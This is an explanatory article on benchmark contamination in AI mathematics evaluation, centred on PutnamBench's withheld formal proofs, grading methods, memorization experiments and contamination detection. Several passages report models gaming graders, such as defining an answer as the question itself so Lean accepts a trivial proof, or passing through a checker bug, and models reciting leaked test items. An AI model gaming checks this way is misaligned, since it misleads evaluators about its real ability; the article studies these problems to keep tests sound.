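# Publishing benchmark problems without their solutions: how withheld proofs limit contamination, and what they cost

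## What does a benchmark item consist of, and what counts as leakage?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers give the same problems to different models and compare the scores. Most of the models are large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of text, much of it copied from the web. If that text includes the problems and their answers, a model may score well by recalling them, and researchers cannot tell from the score alone whether it did.

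Mathematics benchmarks often use problems from competitions or research papers, whose solutions circulate freely. Many benchmark builders therefore publish the problems but withhold the solutions, so that anyone can attempt the test while the worked proofs stay out of models' training data. However, outsiders then cannot check the solutions for mistakes, study them or train on them. How well withholding solutions protects a benchmark depends on which part of a problem leaks and how.

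### One problem and its parts

The Mathematical Association of America runs the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, a yearly exam for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Contestants sit two three-hour sessions of six problems each, labelled A1 to A6 and B1 to B6. Problem B1 of 3 December 1988 is a convenient example because it is among the easiest in the competition's history. Contestants had to show that every composite number (a product ab of two whole numbers that are each at least 2) equals xy + xz + yz + 1 for some positive integers x, y and z. For example, 15 = 3 × 5 is composite, and x = 2, y = 4, z = 1 gives 8 + 2 + 4 + 1 = 15.

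The English wording on the problem sheet, *The Forty-Ninth Annual William Lowell Putnam Competition* (1988), is the item's **informal statement**. An **informal proof** is an argument in the same ordinary mathematical prose. Scholes (1998) called the problem "trivial" and disposed of it in one line:

ab = (a − 1)(b − 1) + (b − 1)·1 + 1·(a − 1) + 1

So x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1 always work, and all three are positive because a and b are at least 2.

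B1 requires only a proof, so it has no **final answer**. Problem B5 on the same sheet has one. Contestants had to find the rank (the number of independent rows) of a certain matrix with 2n + 1 rows. The answer is 2n, and they also had to prove it.

The remaining parts exist only when someone has translated the problem for a computer. *PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) translates each of 640 Putnam problems into the language of one or more proof assistants, programs such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) that check proofs step by step. Translated back into English, its **formal statement** of B1 in Lean is that for all a and b that are at least 2, there exist integers x, y and z, all greater than zero, that satisfy the equation. The definition of "composite" replaces the word itself.

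A small error in such a translation can change the problem. If the translator had forgotten the condition that z is positive, the choice x = ab − 1, y = 1, z = 0 would prove the theorem immediately, and a model could get credit without solving the problem the contestants solved. A formal statement that differs in meaning from the original problem is called a misformalisation.

A **formal proof** is a proof written in the proof assistant's language. Tsoukalas and colleagues print one for B1, nine short lines produced by OpenAI's model GPT-4. The first line introduces a and b with their conditions. The second supplies a − 1, b − 1 and 1 as the values of x, y and z, the same choice as in Scholes's proof. One automated procedure then confirms that the three numbers are positive, and another confirms that the two sides of the equation agree. B1 is unusual in having its formal proof in print, since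 PutnamBench otherwise omits formal proofs to limit leakage, as Tsoukalas (2024) explained when announcing the benchmark.

The **canonical solution** is the answer or proof that a benchmark's creators hold as their reference for a problem. The **proof corpus** is the full set of proofs for the benchmark's problems, whether or not outsiders can read them. An item also needs a **grader**, the person or program that decides whether a model's output counts as correct.

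### Three ways of grading

To grade a final answer, a program extracts it from the model's output and compares it with the reference answer, allowing for different ways of writing the same thing, such as 2n and n + n. *MathArena* (2025), a benchmark of competition problems, used a rule-based parser for this, but the parser became brittle as the problems got harder. Since August 2026, a language model has made the comparison instead, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026). Both methods need the reference answer and check only the final answer against it. The reasoning behind a correct number may still be wrong, as the University of Texas at Austin's *PutnamBench* website points out.

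An informal proof cannot be graded by matching it to a reference solution, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a sentence in common, so a judge has to read it. *MathArena* used human graders for its proof problems, and covered only a small set of competitions because the work was manual. Language models can also act as judges at much lower cost, though Dekoninck and colleagues warn of systematic biases, including a model's preference for its own writing. A judge can use a canonical solution as a reminder of what a complete argument needs, but still has to read the proof, since a valid one may take a different route.

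With formal proofs the proof assistant does the grading. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* sets out the procedure for proofs from an untrusted source, a class in which it includes unreviewed proofs by AI. The tester writes a challenge file containing the formal statement, with the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should go. The model returns a file with the same statement and a proof. A tool called Comparator then checks three things:

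- the statement in the returned file, with every definition it depends on, is identical to the one in the challenge;
- Lean's kernel, the small core program that verifies each logical step, accepts the proof, as do any other kernels the tester has chosen to run;
- the proof rests on no axioms beyond those the tester permits.

This procedure uses no reference proof, so a formal benchmark's creators can grade every submission without releasing a proof or even having one. As the Reference makes clear, Lean cannot establish whether the formal statement is the one its author intended. If a problem is misformalised, Lean still checks submissions exactly, but against the wrong statement.

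Formal problems with a final answer need a further check. In Putnam 2008 B5, the task is to find all continuously differentiable functions that take every rational number to a rational number with the same denominator. The answer is the functions x + n and −x + n, for every integer n. Tsoukalas and colleagues estimate that roughly 60% of Putnam problems require such an answer, and they keep it in a separate definition outside the theorem. A tester can then give the model the answer and request only the proof, or make the model find both. A model that has to find both could define its answer as "all functions with the required property", which makes the theorem true by definition, and Lean would accept the proof. A person or another program therefore has to confirm that the proposed answer really answers the question.

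### Counting attempts

Language models usually produce different outputs on different attempts, so a score depends on how many attempts the tester allows. The measure pass@n is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in n attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, set out the usual way to estimate it. The tester runs the model m times on a problem, where m is at least n, and counts the c attempts that succeed. The estimate for that problem is

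1 − C(m − c, n) / C(m, n)

where C(m, n) is the number of ways to choose n things out of m. The fraction is the chance that n attempts, picked at random from the m, are all failures. The average of the estimate over all problems is pass@n.

Suppose one of ten attempts at a problem succeeds. The estimate is then 10% at n = 1, 50% at n = 5 and 100% at n = 10. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/m)ⁿ would give 41% at n = 5, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. The method also assumes independent attempts, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses. Attempts are not independent if a model reads the error message from its first attempt before making its second.

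A high pass@n is only useful to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues describe the measure as the result of letting an oracle pick the best attempt. In formal proving, Lean serves as the oracle, because anyone with the formal statement can run it on every attempt and keep the one that passes. A person with an informal statement and no answer key has no such oracle. The number of attempts, n, also does not measure effort. Some provers search through many partial proofs, and Tsoukalas and colleagues note that one attempt by such a system can involve many calls to the underlying model.

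### Contamination and its two kinds

Contamination is the presence of benchmark material, or close variants of it, in a model's training data. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, count an item as leaked if it appears in the training data word for word, partly paraphrased, translated or reformatted. Close variants matter because developers commonly filter their data by searching for runs of words shared with known benchmarks, and this misses reworded problems.

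*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a broader definition, which includes any leaked information that signals the correct answer to at least one test example. Under this definition, a research paper could contaminate a test if a builder based a question on it, even if the question never left the builder's computer. Angulo and colleagues put this in a separate category, derivative contamination, because hiding the question doesn't prevent it.

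Benchmaxxing resembles contamination but is not quite the same. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses the term for a developer's efforts to tune a model towards a benchmark without training on the test problems themselves, for instance by training on invented problems of the same type. The two are hard to tell apart when an invented problem is close enough to a real one to count as a variant.

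For benchmarks that withhold their proofs, the important division is between two kinds of contamination:

- **Statement-only leakage**: the model has seen the problem but not its solution.
- **Solution leakage**: the model has seen the problem together with its answer or proof.

Other papers use different names for the same division. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes input contamination from input-and-label contamination, which it considers generally worse because a model can memorise the pair. *DCR* (2025) uses the terms data-level and label-level contamination.

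Problem B1 can leak in either way, depending on which web page a developer copies. The 1988 problem sheet contains the question but no solutions, so training on it alone would cause statement-only leakage. Training on Scholes's page, which has the informal proof, or the PutnamBench website, which has the formal one, would cause solution leakage. A model trained on Scholes's page could reuse his choice of x, y and z but would still have to write valid Lean, whereas a model trained on the PutnamBench page could reproduce the nine lines and pass. The informal proofs of most Putnam problems have been public for years, so any claim about "withheld solutions" needs to specify which solution the builders have withheld.

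An answer counts as solution leakage even when it is reworded, because a model can still infer the correct response from it. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, sort the benchmark questions they find in web text by what accompanies them: the answer in its original form, the answer reworded in ordinary prose, or no answer.

### How benchmark text reaches a model

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, much of it from crawls of the web. Xu and colleagues traced several ways that test problems get into this text. Sometimes the benchmark's builder took the problem from the web. People also copy benchmark items into quizzes and other benchmarks, and print them as examples in papers and blog posts, as the PutnamBench website does with B1.

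In later training, or post-training, developers tune the model on smaller, more carefully chosen material, such as worked solutions or tasks that a program can grade. This material can include benchmark items because public test sets are easy to repurpose in new datasets, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) describes a less obvious source, which earlier researchers had identified. Anyone who tests a closed model sends the problems to the servers of the company that owns it, which may keep the queries as training data. Developers also train small models on the output of large ones, which makes contamination harder to avoid.

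A model with a search tool can look up a problem during the test, even if it never saw the problem in training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three degrees of this: the search returns links to the benchmark's own pages, a document containing the question or its specific context without the answer, or a page with both question and answer. The training data is not contaminated, but the score is compromised in the same way. Angulo and colleagues stress that such leakage belongs to a particular run of a test and not to the benchmark, so the benchmark's builders cannot rule it out in advance. The people who run the test can prevent it, as Dekoninck and colleagues do by giving models software for computation but no internet connection, because the papers behind their questions are public.

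### Five release policies

A builder who wants to limit leakage has to decide which parts of each item to release, and when.

| Release policy | What the public can see | What the benchmark's authors keep to themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Everything public | Statements, final answers and proofs | Nothing |
| Statements only | Statements, and in some cases final answers | The proofs, if they have any |
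| Answers encrypted until a date | Statements and an unreadable file of solutions; after the date, everything | Readable solutions, until they release the key |
| Everything private | Scores, and perhaps a few sample problems | Statements and solutions |
| Problems with no known solution | Statements | Nothing, since nobody has a solution yet |

MathArena is almost fully open. It publishes its questions and the models' outputs, and limits contamination by regularly replacing the questions with new ones. PutnamBench withholds formal proofs but includes final answers. First Proof, a set of research questions from working mathematicians, is the best-known example of a benchmark with encrypted answers.

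A private set is less private than the table suggests, because a model must receive a problem to attempt it. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives the problem statements too. One remedy, mentioned in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, is to have a trusted third party conduct the test.

Unsolved problems have no known solution to leak, but they also have no reference answer to grade against, so the builder needs another way to recognise a correct solution. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest formalising both the conjecture and its negation in Lean and accepting a proof of either.

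## What happens when answers and proofs are in the training data?

A language model learns by predicting text, so training it on a problem followed by its solution makes it more likely to produce that solution when given the problem. After enough repetitions, the model can reproduce the solution even if it couldn't have solved the problem itself, and Lean accepts a memorized formal proof just as it accepts a new one.

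### From repetition to recall

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how many copies of a test set in the training data it takes to inflate scores. They trained small models from scratch on web text plus 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with worked solutions. With up to 10 copies, the models scored about as badly as models that had seen none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the ceiling.

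The researchers then made two altered versions of the problems, one with new wording and the same numbers, and one with the same wording and new numbers. Scores fell to almost zero on both. The models had memorized the text of the solutions and had learned almost no mathematics from them.

Long solutions are harder to recite than short ones because the model has to get every token (a word or part of a word) right. A model that gets each token right 99.9% of the time completes a 100-token solution in 90% of attempts, but a 1,000-token solution in only 37%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that scores fell as solutions got longer. At the highest levels of contamination, however, the models' predictions became more certain further into a solution, and length had almost no effect. A long proof therefore has to appear more times in the training data than a final answer before a model can recite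 it, but its length doesn't prevent recitation.

Training on more fresh text also weakened recall, as did raising the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40.

The models in this experiment were tiny, with at most 344 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so the threshold of about 100 copies may be lower for the models people use today. A single copy of the test set made the reference solutions measurably easier for the models to predict but hardly changed their scores. Discussions of contamination often treat these two effects as one.

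### Paraphrases, discussions and near-duplicates

Rewording a problem does not always defeat recall, so developers need to remove more than word-for-word copies from their training data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists what a filter for exact copies leaves behind: paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions of the problem, and text that other models generated after seeing it. Any of these can point towards the right answer. Two experiments from 2026 give an idea of how much they matter.

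Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, built 2,048 small programming tasks that nobody could solve by reasoning. Each task showed a key and four candidate values, and the correct match appeared only in a private list. A model that had not been trained on the list could only guess, with a 25% chance of being right. Singh then trained pairs of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify an existing model. In each pair, one adapter was trained on the list entries for half of the tasks and the other on the entries for the remaining half. Every task therefore had one score from an adapter trained on its answer and one from an adapter that was not, so differences in difficulty between tasks did not affect the comparison.

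Exposure raised accuracy in all four combinations of model and programming language. The gain ranged from 3.22 percentage points (Mistral 7B on database queries) to 10.66 points (Gemma 4 31B on the same tasks). The gain was similar after Singh paraphrased the tasks, at 3.21 to 10.31 points. After a deeper change that renamed all the data fields, the gain was 2.80 to 5.60 points. This was much smaller than the original gain in two combinations and slightly larger in the other two.

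This result differs from that of Schaeffer and colleagues, whose models failed on every reworded problem, because the two experiments tested different kinds of memory. Singh's tasks kept the same key in all three versions, so the model could still look up the same short fact. The MATH models had to recite a whole text, and the original wording triggered the recitation. A final answer, or the one idea a proof depends on, is probably more like Singh's short fact than a full written solution, so a model would be more likely to recall it when the problem is reworded.

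Singh's effect sizes are weak evidence about ordinary contamination. Singh deliberately trained the adapter on each fact 64 times, and accuracy on the exposed tasks still reached only 28% to 36%.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for naturally occurring near-duplicates of test items in training data. They define a semantic duplicate as a training item with the same logical core as a test item but different wording, so that learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. They searched all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pre-training text for Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish its training data. A program picked out the training items closest in content to each test item, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates.

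Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Together, the filters that developers commonly use removed only 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP ones.

Not all of this is leakage in the usual sense. One MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, which programmers do so often that a training set would normally include it. The researchers' next result is more worrying. They trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a benchmark of 250 reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on that half, and by just as much on the other half, which the model had not seen in any form. Training on exact copies raised accuracy no more than training on rewritten ones. Accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles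 did not change. The researchers call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model gets better at the benchmark without getting better at similar tasks. The detective puzzles are a weak control, though, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on them before the training.

The effect also varied a good deal between benchmarks. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates hardly helped, and one set of rewritten puzzles lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 8.7 points on the half of the benchmark with duplicates and by 7.2 points on the other half. They also raised accuracy on HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks more like a general improvement in programming than an effect of contamination.

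In a last experiment, the researchers mixed duplicates of MuSR puzzles into ordinary training data at a realistic rate. They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem, and they used that rate for each MuSR puzzle. Three different models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the unseen puzzles after this training than after clean training. Because the researchers duplicated 125 puzzles at once, one training example in 20 was a MuSR puzzle, which is a lot for a single benchmark. In Olmo 3, part of the gap came from the cleanly trained model getting worse.

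### How often the answer comes with the question

When a test question appears in web text, its answer is usually there too. Xu and colleagues searched large text collections for the questions of 24 benchmarks. They split each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and counted the question as contaminated if at least 80% of its strings appeared somewhere in the collection. They then used a language model to sort the contaminated questions by the text that appeared next to them.

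| What accompanied the question | The Pile (text up to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (up to 2022) | Web crawl of January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer, in its original form | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
| The answer, reworded | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| No answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| False match | 3.1% | 1% | 3% |

Solution leakage was thus between two and eight times as common as statement-only leakage. But most of these benchmarks had been published with their answers, and many are multiple-choice tests in which each answer is a single line next to the question. A proof can be several pages long and appear on a different website from the problem, so the proportions may be quite different for proof benchmarks.

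This search found fairly little contamination in mathematics. In the January 2025 crawl, 5.5% of the questions in GSM8K (grade-school word problems) were contaminated, as were 0.6% of those in MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, instead searched the complete training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, for a 15-word stretch from the middle of each MATH-500 problem, and found it for 52.9% of the problems long enough to test. In DCLM-baseline, the web text that Xu and colleagues had also searched, the figure was 8.1%. Most of the exposure came from collections that focus on mathematics, so searching only web crawls can miss most of it.

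### Models that write out the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, published in November 2026, caught models in the act of reciting. The researchers tested four public base models, which are models that have been through pre-training but not post-training. They used 20 benchmarks and a simple procedure:

1. They gave the model a few solved examples followed by one test question, as in an ordinary evaluation.
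2. They switched off the rule that normally ends the output after the answer, so the model kept writing until it reached a length limit.
3. A program compared the extra text with all the other items in the same test set, leaving out any that the prompt had contained.

Under the matching rule, an item counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any options or accompanying text, and the reference answer together. The comparison ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but did not accept paraphrases or equivalent answers. For HumanEval, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own reference program, and a different working program did not count.

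Baidu's model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered problem 66 of HumanEval and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, each with its reference program. It also reproduced the original's typo "examble". On GSM8K, it wrote out the next questions with their worked solutions.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval items leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
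| HumanEval+ items leaked | 2.4% | 2.4% | 7.9% | 6.1% |
| OpenBookQA items leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K items leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA items leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 items leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score, all 20 benchmarks | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with no credit for leaked items | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

OpenBookQA is a school-level science test, and GPQA is a graduate-level one. ERNIE had the highest average of the four models. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE had the lowest average and Tencent's Hy3-preview had the highest. The results do not show whether any developer included the test sets on purpose. The same paper also describes signs that a finished model had learned a benchmark's hidden grading rules, which is relevant to how well private tests stay private.

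None of the models reproduced a MATH-500 problem with its answer, but ERNIE reproduced 2.0% of the problem statements, and DeepSeek and MiMo 0.8% each. Only the statements may have leaked into the training data, or the answers may have leaked too and the models wrote them in a slightly different form, which the strict rule would reject. The researchers warn that a zero does not prove that the training data were clean.

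HumanEval+ has the same 164 questions as HumanEval, but its tests are more thorough and many of its reference programs are different. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the questions but few of the HumanEval+ reference programs, so it kept most of its HumanEval+ score. A memorised HumanEval program would often pass the stricter tests too, so 6.1% almost certainly understates how much ERNIE had memorised.

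No benchmark in the study consists of formal proofs. HumanEval is probably the closest, since its solutions are short pieces of code that a computer checks, and it leaked more than any other.

### What leaked items do to a score

Let L be the share of items that leaked, r the share of those that the model gets right, and a its true ability, meaning the share it would get right without any leakage. Its score is then

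L × r + (1 − L) × a

Suppose 30% of the items leaked, the model recalls 95% of them correctly, and its true ability is 40%. The leaked items contribute 0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5% and the others contribute 0.70 × 0.40 = 28%, so leakage raises the score by 16.5 points, to 56.5%.

Giving no credit for leaked items removes the 28.5 points and leaves a score of 28%. This is 12 points below the model's true ability, because the model would have solved 40% of the leaked items without the leak. Excluding the leaked items from the total as well gives a better estimate, since 28 out of the remaining 70 is the correct 40%.

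That works only if the tester has found every leaked item. If the detector finds half of them, giving no credit for the detected items produces a score of 42.25%, which is now slightly too high. Leaving them out gives 49.7%, nearly 10 points too high. The method also assumes that the leaked items are as hard as the others, and that training on them did not help with the rest. The MuSR experiment shows that the last assumption can fail badly.

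The same calculation works for ERNIE's published figures. It scored 59.15% on GPQA, or 32.81% with no credit for leaked questions. As 65.4% of the questions showed no sign of leakage, it must have answered about 50% of those correctly, compared with 76% of the leaked ones. The other three models scored between 47.5% and 50.9% on the whole test. ERNIE's lead therefore seems to come from the leaked questions, since its score on the rest is about level with the other models' overall scores.

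ERNIE's score on GSM8K falls from 91.21% to 17.21%, but only about 20% of the questions could still earn credit. ERNIE answered some 86% of those correctly, slightly more than any of the other models managed on the full test. Although the detector may have missed some leaks among those questions, ERNIE's fall from first place to last mainly reflects how many items leaked. Its lead therefore cannot be trusted, but the fall does not show that it is the weakest of the four models.

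### What detection methods can prove

Searching the training data is the most direct method. A match proves that the text was in the data, though not that the model learned anything from it. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that such searches are possible only for models whose training data is public, and most developers do not publish theirs. The semantic search that Spiesberger and colleagues used finds many paraphrases that exact matching misses, but it relies on a language model to judge what counts as a duplicate.

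When the training data is secret, testers have to infer contamination from the model's behaviour. In one popular test, they give the model the first part of a problem and see whether it completes the rest word for word. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used this test to examine a finding by several groups that Qwen2.5 models got better at mathematics even when their training rewarded random or wrong answers, which seldom worked with other models. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of them exactly, but it completed almost none of the problems published after its training. The paper concludes that contamination makes the earlier findings about these models unreliable. The test only checks recall of the problem statements, so it does not show whether the model had also seen the solutions.

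Anand used seven other models to check how often this test raises false alarms. When the models were given the first 60% of each problem and had to complete the rest exactly, the test raised none on the 2026 AIME, a US high-school contest newer than all seven. When they were given the first 80%, it wrongly flagged 6.2% of cases, because AIME problems tend to end with a short request, such as "Find m+n", that a model can guess. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives other examples of predictable text, such as lists of dates or US presidents, that models can continue correctly without having seen the passage.

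The test can also miss contamination. One model Anand tested, a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, completed only 2.6% of the MATH-500 problems exactly. It may have lost the ability to reproduce the leaked problems while still benefiting from them, though Anand says this is not proven.

The continuation test in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gives stronger evidence when it succeeds, because the prompt contains no part of the item that the model writes out. The one known exception is WinoGrande, which consists of pairs of sentences that differ by a single word, so a model that sees one can write the other. All four base models "leaked" 12.6% to 14.4% of that test, but the researchers do not count this as evidence.

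Another method tests for contamination using the order of the items. A model that has never seen a benchmark should not assign a higher probability to its published order than to a shuffled one. If a model does, the tester can calculate how likely that result would be by chance. *Excess Separability* describes this as the most statistically careful of the methods that don't need the training data. But it detects only benchmarks that leaked as a whole file. It misses paraphrases and problems that leaked one at a time, so it would not detect a Putnam solution posted on someone's personal website.

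Other detectors measure how confident the model is in the words of a test item. They do badly on contamination from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for good answers. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, explain that this training rewards whole answers and does not directly make particular words more likely. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing methods performed close to random guessing in this setting. Both papers propose methods that do better. LaRA's method examines the model's internal activity instead of its output.

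A test that finds nothing is hard to interpret. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, cite an earlier study of 25 models in which only 201 of 335 contamination audits reached the right conclusion. They also give a rough formula for the smallest leaked share that an audit has an 80% chance of detecting, if it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm:

smallest detectable share ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

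Here m is the number of items tested, and e is the difference between the detector's average scores for items the model has seen and items it has not, divided by the standard deviation for unseen items. A higher e means the detector separates the two groups better. With e = 0.5 and a benchmark the size of PutnamBench (640 problems), the smallest detectable share of leaked problems is about 20%, so 100 leaked problems could easily go unnoticed. The formula is less reliable for small benchmarks. In the researchers' own trials, the small sample sizes calculated with it failed in all nine cases. They also found that paraphrased items, the hardest kind of leak to filter out of the training data, left a weaker trace than exact copies and so are also harder to detect afterwards.

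## Why publish the problem statements but hold back the proofs?

Testers can seldom prove that a model has trained on a benchmark's solutions, so many benchmark builders try to keep the solutions out of training data. For formal proofs, they can do this easily by publishing each theorem without its proof.

### The argument for releasing only the statements

When the statements are public, anyone can run the test on any model without the builders' permission. Outsiders can also check the problems for mistakes. Tsoukalas announced PutnamBench on the Lean community's chat forum in July 2024, and 23 minutes later a reader pointed out that the Lean version of one problem probably did not mean what its creators intended.

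Outsiders can still grade proofs when the benchmark's own are withheld, because Lean can check a proof without a reference proof. If the builders of a final-answer benchmark withheld the answer key, every tester would depend on them for grading. With Lean, testers depend on the checker instead, and it has failed at least once. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug, fixed in Lean 4.20.0, that let a command called `apply?` report success without producing a properly verified theorem. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug, two of them for PutnamBench problems.

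Withholding proofs also makes it harder for models to memorize them. The protection is stronger if nobody has written the proofs, because a written proof may still leak into training data even if it is kept secret. PutnamBench relied on this stronger protection, since its creators, as Tsoukalas told the forum, had not written any canonical proofs.

Publishing the proofs and asking developers not to train on them would be simpler. Yousefzadeh and Cao (2025), in *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning*, want every benchmark to include its proofs, but they also present the objection that once a formal proof is public, it is nearly impossible to keep it out of training. They blame this problem on developers who keep their training data secret. If developers published the data, anyone could check it for overlap with the test, and nobody would need to withhold proofs.

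Yousefzadeh and Cao also doubt that public proofs spoil a benchmark as quickly as people fear. Their example is miniF2F, an older benchmark made up largely of school-level competition problems. Yousefzadeh and others released formal proofs of its International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but as of July 2025 the best provers still failed on most of them. This is weak evidence, because nobody outside the companies knew whether those provers had trained on the proofs.

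### What PutnamBench contains and what it leaves out

The 2024 release of PutnamBench has 1,692 formal statements of 640 problems. All 640 are in Lean and Isabelle, and 412 are also in Rocq. The Lean set has since grown to 672. Two doctoral students and five undergraduates wrote the statements by hand over several months. A statement took about 25 minutes to write in one language, and a second person spent about 10 minutes checking it. The problems date from 1962 onwards. Algebra and analysis are the most common subjects, while geometry and probability are scarce because the proof assistants' libraries had little support for them.

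Tsoukalas and colleagues contrast their benchmark with MATH and GSM8K, whose solutions are public. They write that in PutnamBench "the target output has never been produced". A formal proof requires a formal statement, and as far as they knew, nobody had formalised a large collection of Putnam problems. They also searched the main repositories of formal mathematics in each language and found no matching theorems or proofs. The PutnamBench website has a stronger claim, that direct contamination "is not possible" because no formal proofs exist for any of the problems. That was never quite true, since the same page includes the proof of 1988 B1.

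The team tried to keep the claim as close to true as it could. In its experiments, provers solved six problems across the three languages. The paper prints some of the resulting proofs as examples, but the benchmark's files contain none.

In an early version of the README, the guide that accompanies the code, they also "kindly ask" users not to write formal proofs for any of the problems. This request must be meant for people who would write proofs by hand, since the models under test have to write them. Anyone who wants a place on the public leaderboard has to contact Tsoukalas privately and must not post proofs publicly as confirmation. The team also requires a paper or preprint that describes the method.

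The public learns how a prover works and how many problems it solved, but does not see the proofs. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) is a recent example. On 25 August 2026, the company sent its results for all 672 Lean problems to the PutnamBench team for verification. Its public account gives statistics about the proofs, such as their average length of 924 lines.

### Separating the answer from the theorem

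Problems that ask for an answer are awkward to formalise, because "find all functions such that" is not a statement that can be true or false. The miniF2F benchmark includes the answer in the theorem, so the task is to prove that the given answer is right. This tells the model something that human contestants have to discover, and it can also weaken the problem. *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a 1962 Olympiad problem that asked contestants to find every real number satisfying an inequality. One formal version with the answer built in requires a proof that all such numbers lie in a certain interval, but not that every number in the interval works.

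PutnamBench keeps the answer in a separate definition, called a factored solution. For 2008 B5, a problem about functions that preserve denominators, the definition is the set of functions x + n and −x + n, and the theorem states that a function has the required property if and only if it belongs to that set. The model has to fill in the definition itself in the find-and-prove task but is given the answer in the prove-only task.

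B5 shows how the tasks differ. Given the answer, half of the proof is easy, because adding a whole number to a fraction in lowest terms, or changing its sign, doesn't change the denominator. The answer helps little with the other half, which is to show that no other function works. One way is to take a rational number r/s and compare f(r/s) with f(r/s + 1/(sn)) for larger and larger n. Both values are whole multiples of 1/(sn), so the slope between the two points is a whole number. The derivative at r/s is the limit of these slopes, so it is a whole number too. Because the derivative is continuous, it must be the same whole number everywhere, so f is a straight line. Checking a few fractions then rules out every slope except 1 and −1.

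Tsoukalas and colleagues expected that finding the answer could be most of the difficulty in such problems. They did not test this, because they ran their own provers with the correct answers filled in. Liu and colleagues later tested it, using GPT-OSS-120B to find answers and Goedel-Prover-V2 to write proofs. At the time, 340 of the 660 Lean problems in PutnamBench had a separate answer, and GPT-OSS-120B answered 293 of those correctly (86%). Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 43 of the 660 theorems when given the correct answers, and 36 when it had to rely on GPT-OSS-120B's. For this pair of models, finding the answers was much easier than proving them correct.

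However, the models may have memorized some of those answers. PutnamBench withholds proofs but publishes its answers in the same files as the theorems. Neither model's developer has released its training data, so Liu and colleagues acknowledge that contamination may have inflated their results. The published answers don't matter for the prove-only task, since the model receives the answer anyway. In the find-and-prove task, though, a model trained on PutnamBench's files has already seen the answer it must find.

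The find-and-prove task also has a loophole: a model can copy the question into its answer. Tsoukalas told the forum that a grader can insist on "true" or "false" for yes-or-no questions, but he knew of no general rule for what counts as a proper answer when the answer is a formula or a set. Liu and colleagues often saw models copy the question this way when the models could see the blank definition, and had to remove the false successes by hand.

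### The ideas behind the proofs are public

PutnamBench's policy protects the formal proofs but not the arguments behind them, because informal solutions to most Putnam problems are public. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on the informal proofs can cause "indirect contamination", but add that producing a formal proof was still a major difficulty for every method at the time.

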